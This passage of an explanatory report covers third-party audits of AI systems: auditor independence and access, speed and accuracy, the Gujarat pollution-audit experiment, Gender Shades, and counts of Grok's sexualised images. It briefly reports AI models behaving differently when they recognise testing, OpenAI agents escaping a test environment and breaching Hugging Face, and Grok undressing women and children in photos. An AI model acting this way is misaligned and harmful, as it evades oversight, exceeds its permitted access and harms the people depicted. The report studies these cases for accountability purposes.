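# Third-party audits of AI systems and how their design affects speed, accuracy and accountability

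## What an AI audit is and how to judge one

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, with a reported finding at the end. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own published promises. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, recognises faces or estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and more recently the general-purpose models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Auditing is much older than AI. Accountants audit company accounts, and inspectors audit nursing homes, aircraft makers and organic farms. In all these fields, people rely on things they cannot check for themselves.

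A third-party audit, done by someone who neither built nor bought the system, offers a way around that difficulty. How well it works depends on its design, which can be judged by how soon the audit produces findings, how often they are right, and whether anyone is accountable for them.

### Audits, evaluations and assurance

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", typically of compliance with standards set in advance. The term overlaps with "evaluation" and "verification". In AI, "evaluation" usually has a narrower meaning: a test of what a system can do or tends to do, such as whether a model can write working code for a cyberattack. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's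 figure for the computing power it used in training.

An audit may include both, but it also needs a standard and a conclusion. A model's score on a test of hacking skill is an evaluation result. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with the limit the company promised to stay within and reports whether the company did so.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "assurance" in one of its two senses, to mean a type of work that is broader and friendlier than an audit. In this sense, an assurance professional examines both how an organisation built a system and what the system does, returns at several stages of the system's life, and recommends improvements. The paper uses "audit" for work that mostly happens after deployment and looks for failures to comply.

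Brundage and colleagues define assurance as the degree of confidence that an audit justifies, and they propose four levels. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and largely takes the company's statements at face value. At the second, the auditor works for months and relies mainly on direct evidence. They consider the highest level, which would rule out deliberate deception by the company, infeasible today. This sense of assurance is the more useful one for comparing audits, because two reports with the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust.

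Many so-called AI audits would not count as audits in an older industry. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) list three conditions that aerospace audits meet: the auditors come from outside, they follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and they test at the level where the fault would occur, so they test the whole system for faults of the whole system. The researchers then screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that look beyond the model to how a system's parts work together. Only 58 qualified, and nearly two-thirds of those proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

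### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, the company or public body being examined (the auditee) audits itself. In a second-party audit, a contractor or customer working with the auditee does the audit. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the auditee does it.

Internal auditors usually have more access to a system, though outside auditors are usually freer to disclose what they find. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed people who work on AI audits. No first-party auditors reported lacking necessary access to data or to technical parts of the system, but 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors did. Half of the third-party auditors always disclosed their results, whereas first- and second-party auditors reported being unable to. The groups were tiny (12, 16 and 11 people), so the direction of these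 differences is more reliable than their size.

The line between second and third parties is hard to draw. Costanza-Chock and colleagues reserve "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the auditee. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues report a looser convention that also includes ostensibly independent firms hired for the audit, while journalists and academics who investigate uninvited do not conventionally count as auditors at all. The label also has commercial value. When pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed a study of its product as a third-party audit, many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

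Auditors can be graded on how independent they are of the organisation they audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a 2026 protocol, ranks self-review lowest, followed by review by a second team in the same organisation, then by a separate organisation that the auditee engages and pays. An auditor engaged by a body such as a regulator or insurer ranks above that. Independence is one of three scores, and the lowest of the three becomes the audit's overall grade, so excellent evidence cannot make up for a compromised auditor. Raji and colleagues similarly write that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and has to do little afterwards.

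### Four parties and six questions

Besides the auditee and the auditor, most arrangements involve a regulator and the public. The regulator may set the criteria, approve auditors, punish failures or do the auditing itself. The public includes both the people who use a system and the people it is used on, and these groups can have different interests. For example, police officers use a crime-prediction tool, but local residents are affected by its results.

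Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields from finance to health care and broke their design into five features: the choice of target and scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's privileges, professional standards, and what happens after the audit. Adding timing to their list gives six questions to ask about any audit arrangement. Who chooses and pays the auditor? What standard does the auditor apply? What may the auditor see? When does the auditor report the findings? Who may read them? What happens if they are bad?

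It matters who chooses and pays the auditor because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a motive to please the client. The standard the auditor applies matters too, because people can judge the same facts differently. In one study cited by Raji and colleagues, food safety inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspections more consistent. For AI, Raji and colleagues recommend replacing an open question such as "Is there bias?" with a legal one, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of US fair housing law. However, very detailed rules can encourage auditors to tick boxes and stop thinking.

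Much of the debate about access concerns how far an auditor may look inside a model. Black-box access allows the auditor only to submit inputs and read outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of deeper access. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how many of the audited model's internal layers the auditor could read, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was.

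Queries and computing capacity mattered more than the auditor's level of access for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Detecting lies by large language models depended crucially on access to one internal layer, but not on access to more. A black-box audit may therefore be adequate for measuring bias but inadequate when the company might cheat. The first two experiments used small, purpose-built classifiers, so the exact trade-offs between queries, computing capacity and access may not hold for commercial systems.

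Advance notice can distort an audit's findings even when auditors have good access. In another study that Raji and colleagues cite, patients in 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. AI audits have the added problem that the model itself may recognise it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

The last two questions, about readers and consequences, are often linked. For example, the US board that oversees financial auditors rewards audit firms that fix certain defects found by its inspectors within 12 months by keeping those defects out of the public record.

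A recent investigation shows how much an audit's terms can shape what an outsider learns. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external inquiry, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the two sides had agreed on seven questions beforehand, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

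### Speed

The speed of an audit is best understood as the time from a change in the system to a finding that someone can act on. Testing may take less of that time than the steps before and after it. The earlier steps are choosing an auditor and negotiating access. The later ones are drafting the report, getting the auditee's comments and redacting sensitive material before publication.

The delay matters because a new model can make an audit's finding out of date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company replaces its model every 4 months and an audit begins on the day of each release. If the audit takes 3 months, its finding describes the model in service for only 1 month in every 4, or 25% of the time. If it takes 6 weeks, the finding is current for about 2.5 months in every 4, or about 62% of the time. In general, if a new model arrives every T months and the finding takes d months,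 the finding is current for a share 1 − d/T of the time. If d exceeds T, the share is zero, and every report describes a model that the company has already retired.

The arithmetic overstates the problem in one respect. A new model often inherits the old one's weaknesses, and a finding about a company's security or decision-making will outlast several releases. Brundage and colleagues, who warn that some conclusions may mislead "within days or weeks", suggest setting the frequency of audits according to what is being audited: governance once or twice a year, models and systems after each major release or incident, and whatever changes fastest through automated monitoring. Auditors can also start before release, provided the company ships the version they test.

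A faster audit can miss problems that a slower one would catch. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very wide uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. The extra months and money let auditors notice when a company's practice departs from its paperwork, or when it has shown only its most flattering test results. But waiting also has risks. Verma and colleagues point out that when an audit follows deployment, remedies may come late and harm may spread in the meantime.

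### Accuracy

An auditor can err by clearing a system that does not meet the criteria (a false pass) or by flagging one that does (a false alarm).

In another invented example, 20 of 100 systems are unsafe. One auditor catches 70% of the unsafe systems and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A weaker auditor raises the same number of false alarms but catches only 30% of the unsafe systems.

| | Auditor catches 70% | Auditor catches 30% |
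|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems flagged | 14 | 6 |
| Unsafe systems passed | 6 | 14 |
| Safe systems flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Safe systems passed | 72 | 72 |
| Unsafe share of all that pass | 6 of 78 (7.7%) | 14 of 86 (16%) |

Without an audit, a randomly chosen system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The weaker auditor's approval lowers that chance to 16%. This reduction is hardly worth having, and the approval could do harm if buyers take it as proof of safety and drop their own precautions.

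The result also depends on how common unsafe systems are. If b is the share of audited systems that are unsafe, c the share of unsafe systems the auditor catches and f the share of safe systems the auditor wrongly flags, then the share of passed systems that are unsafe is b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]. If b rises from 20% to 50%, 25% of the systems passed by even the better auditor are unsafe.

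Neither an auditor's false-pass rate nor their false-flag rate means much alone, because an auditor who flags every system will never issue a false pass. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* therefore requires auditors whose detection performance is known to report it together with their rate of false flags. These rates are hard to measure in practice because nobody knows how many of the systems are unsafe. One remedy is a backcheck, in which a second person repeats part of the audit to see whether the first auditor reported truthfully.

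However, a backcheck repeats the audit, so it will also miss anything the audit's standard leaves out. Raji and colleagues note that until 2019, the US government's regular test of commercial face recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. For years it therefore missed that the software misidentified Asian and African American people far more often than white men, in the worst cases 100 times as often.

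### Accountability and democratic control

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum" in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test to AI, asking whether the forum can request information, discuss it and impose a sanction. An audit supplies information, but it doesn't make a company more accountable unless someone who reads it can fine the company, withdraw a permit or stop buying from it.

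The auditee is accountable for the system, while the auditor is accountable for examining it properly and reporting honestly. Raji and colleagues explain that in US food safety, the regulator may withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to a disease outbreak. Either kind of accountability can exist without the other. A careful, closely supervised auditor may report to a company that is free to ignore the report, and a regulator may punish companies based on audits that nobody checks.

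Democratic control is a wider idea. It is the power of voters, legislatures and affected people to learn about a system, contest it, change it or stop it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues argue for a duty to tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, because they can't ask for more information or contest the result unless they know. They add that in the public sector, this notice lets communities demand oversight and weigh in on whether to deploy a system at all.

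A company can be accountable to a regulator in private while the public learns almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues accept some of this secrecy because auditors need access to secrets that a company would not make public. They would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. This is reasonable for the sake of accuracy, but voters must then rely on the regulator's judgement. Some questions are also outside the scope of an audit. An auditor may find that a program for detecting welfare fraud meets every criterion, and the city's residents may still decide they do not want it.

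### What AI audits lacked in 2022

In 2022, Raji and colleagues found that policy proposals, mainly in the United States, concentrated on audits that companies would commission, control and pay for themselves. Such audits invited conflicts of interest and tended to neglect the people a system affected. Proposals that allowed outside auditors often limited them to academics or government agencies, and the agencies lacked the staff. Raji and colleagues considered the lack of access for outside auditors the most serious weakness. Companies had threatened or obstructed outside investigators, while every established audit system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information.

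Costanza-Chock and colleagues documented the same weakness from the auditors' side, using 10 interviews and 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Of the 43 people asked for a link to their audit process, four linked to any results. About 65% said that auditees would not commit to fixing the problems they found, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee never made. The sample was small and mostly American, but auditors have no obvious reason to overstate how often their clients ignored them.

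Raji and colleagues proposed a national system for reporting harmful incidents, so that auditors would know where to look, and an oversight board to set standards and vet auditors. They also proposed mediated access to companies' systems and a registry of audit results, open to the public or to vetted applicants. Raji had presented the first three ideas at a Stanford conference the year before (Stanford HAI, *Radical Proposal*, 2021).

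Costanza-Chock and colleagues called for mandatory independent audits against clear standards, notice to affected people, and disclosure of key findings. They also recommended reporting incidents, involving the people most at risk of harm in audits, and formally evaluating auditors. In their survey, 95% of respondents favoured compulsory audits and 82% favoured compulsory disclosure of at least some results. The two papers differ somewhat on accreditation. Raji and colleagues judged that evidence from other industries strongly supported it, while the survey's respondents ranked it among their lowest priorities, and critics feared it would shut out journalists and community groups.

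Since then, Illinois and California have passed laws on AI auditing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still describes auditors as short of shared standards, tools and protections, although part of its evidence is the 2022 survey. One of the 2022 recommendations was to stop auditees from choosing and paying their own auditors. Researchers had already tested this in a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

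## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays auditors

In most audit markets, the audited organisation hires and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with Gujarat's pollution regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose which factories would have a reformed audit, so other differences between these factories and the rest are unlikely to explain the results.

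Randomised evidence on auditors' independence is rare, and writers on AI audits have relied on the Gujarat experiment. Raji and colleagues cite it to argue that a regulator should choose AI auditors or that a central fund should pay them. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, and Illinois's law on developers of the most capable AI models let companies choose and pay their own auditors.

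### The old arrangement

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the experiment's funders, the Gujarat High Court responded by requiring outside audits of polluting plants. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measured its air and water pollution. They sent a report by the following February to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

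The system had formal safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants still hired and paid the auditors and could shop around for a lenient one.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements. The board, the auditors and the plants all told them the audits were unreliable. Accrediting and rotating auditors, which proposals for AI audits also include, had not solved the problem.

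### The reform

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, during the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 plants under the reformed system and left 240 under the old one.

Under the reform, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about 10 days later. Auditors knew that backchecks would happen but not when or where.

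In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by the gap between each auditor's readings and the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

### False passes and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The discrepancy was especially large for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but only 41% were in the backchecks.

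Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the backcheck readings fell in that range. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the backchecks would have clustered there too.

Under the old system, the share of readings within the limit, across all pollutants, was 29 percentage points higher in audits than in backchecks. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained under the reform. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

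About 3 in 10 plants filed no audit report in a typical year, which could have skewed the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this, the reform's effect fell only slightly, to 19 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one, so the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors.

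The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% reduction.

The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence on false passes. The result depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and the fall shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had records of violations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

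The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many remained above the limit. These plants probably cut the most because more honest audits put them at the greatest risk of penalties. The board ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's utilities, in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over 10 times the limit.

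### The auditor's incentive

A simple inequality describes the auditor's choice. Let V be the expected value of the future business that a false pass brings, p the chance that someone catches it, and F the penalty if they do. An auditor who cares only about money gains from a false pass when

V > p × F.

Random assignment lowers the auditor's gain from a false report (V), because the plant can no longer reward the auditor by rehiring it. Central payment lowers V further, because the plant can't make the fee depend on the result. Backchecks raise the chance of being caught (p). Linking pay to accuracy raises the auditor's loss if caught (F), since a dishonest auditor loses part of the fee even if the regulator takes no action. A generous fixed fee can also raise F by giving the auditor more to lose from being struck off.

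The example below uses invented numbers, in rupees, to show how the parts combine. V stays above zero under random assignment because a plant could still offer a bribe. The chance of being caught is lower than the 20% backcheck rate because a mismatch does not always lead to punishment.

| Arrangement | V | p | F | p × F | Does a false pass pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
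| Random assignment and central payment only | 2,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Backchecks only | 10,000 | 8% | 100,000 | 8,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment, central payment and backchecks | 2,000 | 8% | 100,000 | 8,000 | No |
| All of these, plus pay linked to accuracy | 2,000 | 8% | 150,000 | 12,000 | No |

With other numbers, one part might be enough on its own, but Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts reinforce one another. Without backchecks, a plant could undo the effect of a higher fee with a bribe, and auditors known for leniency would still attract work if they weren't assigned at random.

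The inequality leaves out the money an auditor saves by inventing readings instead of taking them. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been skipping the measurements would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit by starting to take them. The reform raised the average fee by 21,000 rupees, slightly less than that. Higher pay alone would therefore have given many auditors little reason to change.

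The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test them separately. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the reform had been falling, but they jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. There was no such jump under the old system, which suggests that the payments made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time.

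### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it also needed the High Court's approval and took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. However, 3ie found that by 2019 the board had not introduced on-site backchecks, and its officials read the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the others for later.

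Gujarat adopted a version of the reform that the experiment had not tested. Someone reading a report may catch a careless auditor but is unlikely to catch one who invents plausible numbers. The 80% fall in false passes is therefore not a reliable guide to how the statewide system performs. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar reforms but made no changes.

In August 2025, India's national government issued rules that assign environmental auditors to projects at random nationwide. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules also bar auditors from projects where they have financial, family or earlier consulting ties. In Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, two law students criticise the rules for not requiring publication of audit reports and for letting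 a government official's report prevail when the official and the auditor disagree. This could allow officials to correct lenient auditors but also to overrule honest ones. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting an agency to run the scheme.

### Evidence from financial auditing

Financial auditing is a test of inspection without the other parts of the reform. After the energy company Enron collapsed, a 2002 US law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine them or stop them from practising. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In the inequality, the board raises p and F but does little to change V.

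The most relevant evidence that Raji and colleagues cite compares auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not, most of whom worked for foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection did better work. This agrees with the Gujarat result but is weaker evidence, because Raji and colleagues do not give the size of the difference and the auditors were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Countries that keep American inspectors out may have weaker auditing for other reasons.

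Other evidence from finance suggests that inspection solves only part of the problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as one would expect if V affects its judgement. Raji and colleagues cite research in which auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later.

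Requiring companies to change auditors regularly is a milder way to reduce V, and the evidence for it is mixed. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, replacing the lead partner on an audit brought few benefits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years afterwards. A new auditor may bring a fresh perspective but must learn the client's business from scratch. But in an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

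### What carries over to AI

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* argues that a suitably adapted version of the reform would probably work in other audit markets, but Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. AI audits have the same conflict of interest, since an auditor whom the company can replace has a reason to be lenient. Whether the reform would fix it depends on the kind of audit.

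Pollution has an agreed unit and a legal limit. If an auditor and a backchecker use the same equipment and repeatedly get very different readings, the auditor is probably careless or dishonest. Some AI audits can be checked in much the same way. A second auditor can, for example, recalculate the rates at which a hiring tool selects men and women. This can be more exact than remeasuring smoke, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, but a company can save the version of the model that the first auditor tested.

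Many AI audits instead require a judgement on which honest experts may disagree, such as whether a company has done enough to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Backchecks could still establish whether the first auditor ran the tests and reported the results correctly, but not whether the conclusion was right. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second expert would be risky, because it would reward them for guessing what that expert would say.

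Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and their standard audit took about three days at each plant. An auditor of an advanced AI company may need months to understand its systems, and few organisations have the skills. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A regulator could also choose from a short list of qualified auditors and set the fee itself, which would still stop the company from rewarding a lenient report.

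The reform corrected dishonesty rather than a lack of skill. Gujarat's auditors had instruments that worked, and the main problem was that they didn't use them or didn't report what they found. An honest AI auditor may still clear a dangerous model because the available tests miss the danger, and making the auditor independent can't prevent that.

Accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was already willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Independent AI audits would need a similarly willing regulator to have the same effect.

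## Researchers who audit without the company's permission

Gujarat's auditors could enter a factory because a court had ordered the audits. Researchers who examine AI systems often have no such backing. They test a product as ordinary customers, or collect what it posts in public, then publish what they find. The company can't choose these auditors or edit their reports, but it doesn't have to help them.

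Two cases show what audits without the company's permission can achieve: a 2018 study of face-analysis software and its 2019 follow-up, and several counts of the sexualised images that the chatbot Grok posted in the winter of 2025–26.

### Gender Shades

In 2017, several companies sold software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. None of the three companies had published accuracy figures for the feature in its documentation.

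Existing collections of test photos contained few darker-skinned women. They made up 4.4% of the people in one collection released by the US government, so a program that misclassified every one of them could still be more than 95% accurate overall. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this collection.

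The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| | All faces | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's software misclassifying 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else.

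Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so the study was not fully independent of one of the three companies. However, the paper describes the test in enough detail for others to repeat it.

### What the companies changed

The researchers borrowed a custom from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw gives the maker time to fix it before publishing. They sent the three companies the paper, with the company names removed, on 19 December 2017. *The New York Times* made the findings public 52 days later. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

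Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. They also tested two companies that the first study had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5%.

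IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which suggests that being named in the audit led them to improve. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which the audit didn't name, is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse starting point.

The companies may also have tuned their products to this particular test. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but anyone could have rebuilt the collection from the paper. IBM did run its own version of the test, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. Because there was no agreed standard for the test, each side could choose its own scoring rule, and that choice determined the result.

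### Amazon's objections

Amazon publicly disputed the 2019 findings. Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing* reports the objections of Matt Wood, an executive in Amazon's cloud business. Wood argued that guessing a person's sex is different from matching a face to a name, the task that worried critics of police use. He said police should accept only matches with at least 99% confidence, and that the researchers had tested a version Amazon replaced in November 2018. Amazon's own test on 12,000 images had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

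Buolamwini answered most of these points, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She said some customers keep using old versions and asked how many had switched. Amazon had not disclosed who was in its 12,000 images, so nobody could check its result. As for the 99% threshold, an Oregon sheriff's office that used Amazon's software told Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold, though it later added that it used the software only for leads.

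Amazon was right that the audit had not measured face matching, and a product can do badly at the task the audit measured and well at face matching. But Amazon asked the public to trust an internal test in place of a published one, and its advice on thresholds protected nobody if police ignored it. Twenty-six researchers, including a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, defended the audit and urged Amazon to stop selling the software to police, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

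Amazon paused police use of the software in June 2020, more than a year later. That month, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. All three acted after mass protests over racial justice, so the audit was at most one cause among several.

### Counting Grok's images

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns the social network X. X users can tag Grok under someone's post and ask it to alter a photo in it, and Grok posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in other people's photos.

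The first large-scale figures came from AI Forensics, a European non-profit organisation. On 2 January 2026 it collected 20,000 images that Grok had generated over the previous eight days. Bouchaud (2026) reported in *Grok Unleashed* on 5 January that 53% of them showed people in minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis. A Google model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 gave similar proportions. The report appeared eight days after Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls.

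Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a 24-hour period.

Larger estimates followed on 22 January. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used AI models to classify 525,000 of Grok's images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They also reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, had judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised. From this, the Center estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days were sexualised.

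To estimate the number of images from a sample percentage, researchers need a total, which X did not supply. Conger and colleagues took theirs from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Sampling error is also proportionally larger for rare images than for common ones. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of 23,000, but with so few cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The equivalent margin for the estimate of three million is only about 30,000 either way.

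The published percentages differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. The last row of the table comes from a later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026).

| Source | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
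| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3% |

The January counts agree fairly well on scale. Oh's hourly figure works out to about 160,000 images a day, and the estimate by Conger and colleagues to about 200,000. But none of the January researchers could tell how many of the people depicted had consented. The Center counted any image of a person in swimwear, which would include images people had requested of themselves.

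Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring abuse. They examined about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of them as explicit requests for intimate images that Grok had fulfilled. A person reviewed them all and rejected 42%. In 57 of the remaining 1,526, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The high rejection rate is a reason for caution about counts that rely mostly on AI models, although a bikini is easier to recognise than an abusive request. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, which suggests that banning a few accounts would have helped.

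### What X and regulators did

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, before anyone had published large-scale figures. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) lists what followed. On 3 January, Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 8 January, the European Commission told X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Around the same time, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation the same day. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. X then announced that it had stopped Grok's account from making intimate images of real people. The Commission later opened a formal investigation.

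Complaints from victims and reports by journalists had therefore started the official response, and the audits added evidence of the problem's scale. Only the counts by AI Forensics and Oh appeared before X's first restriction, and the most thorough January estimates came a week after the second restriction.

Outside researchers also checked whether the restrictions worked. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, but Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit images than its account on X ever had. Fontana and colleagues measured a share of 3% in February and March, but they used a narrower definition and had no data from before the restrictions, so their result cannot be used to determine whether abuse kept falling.

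X and xAI did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment. Musk had already sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, alleging that it broke the law by collecting data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026.

### Why some outside audits are faster than others

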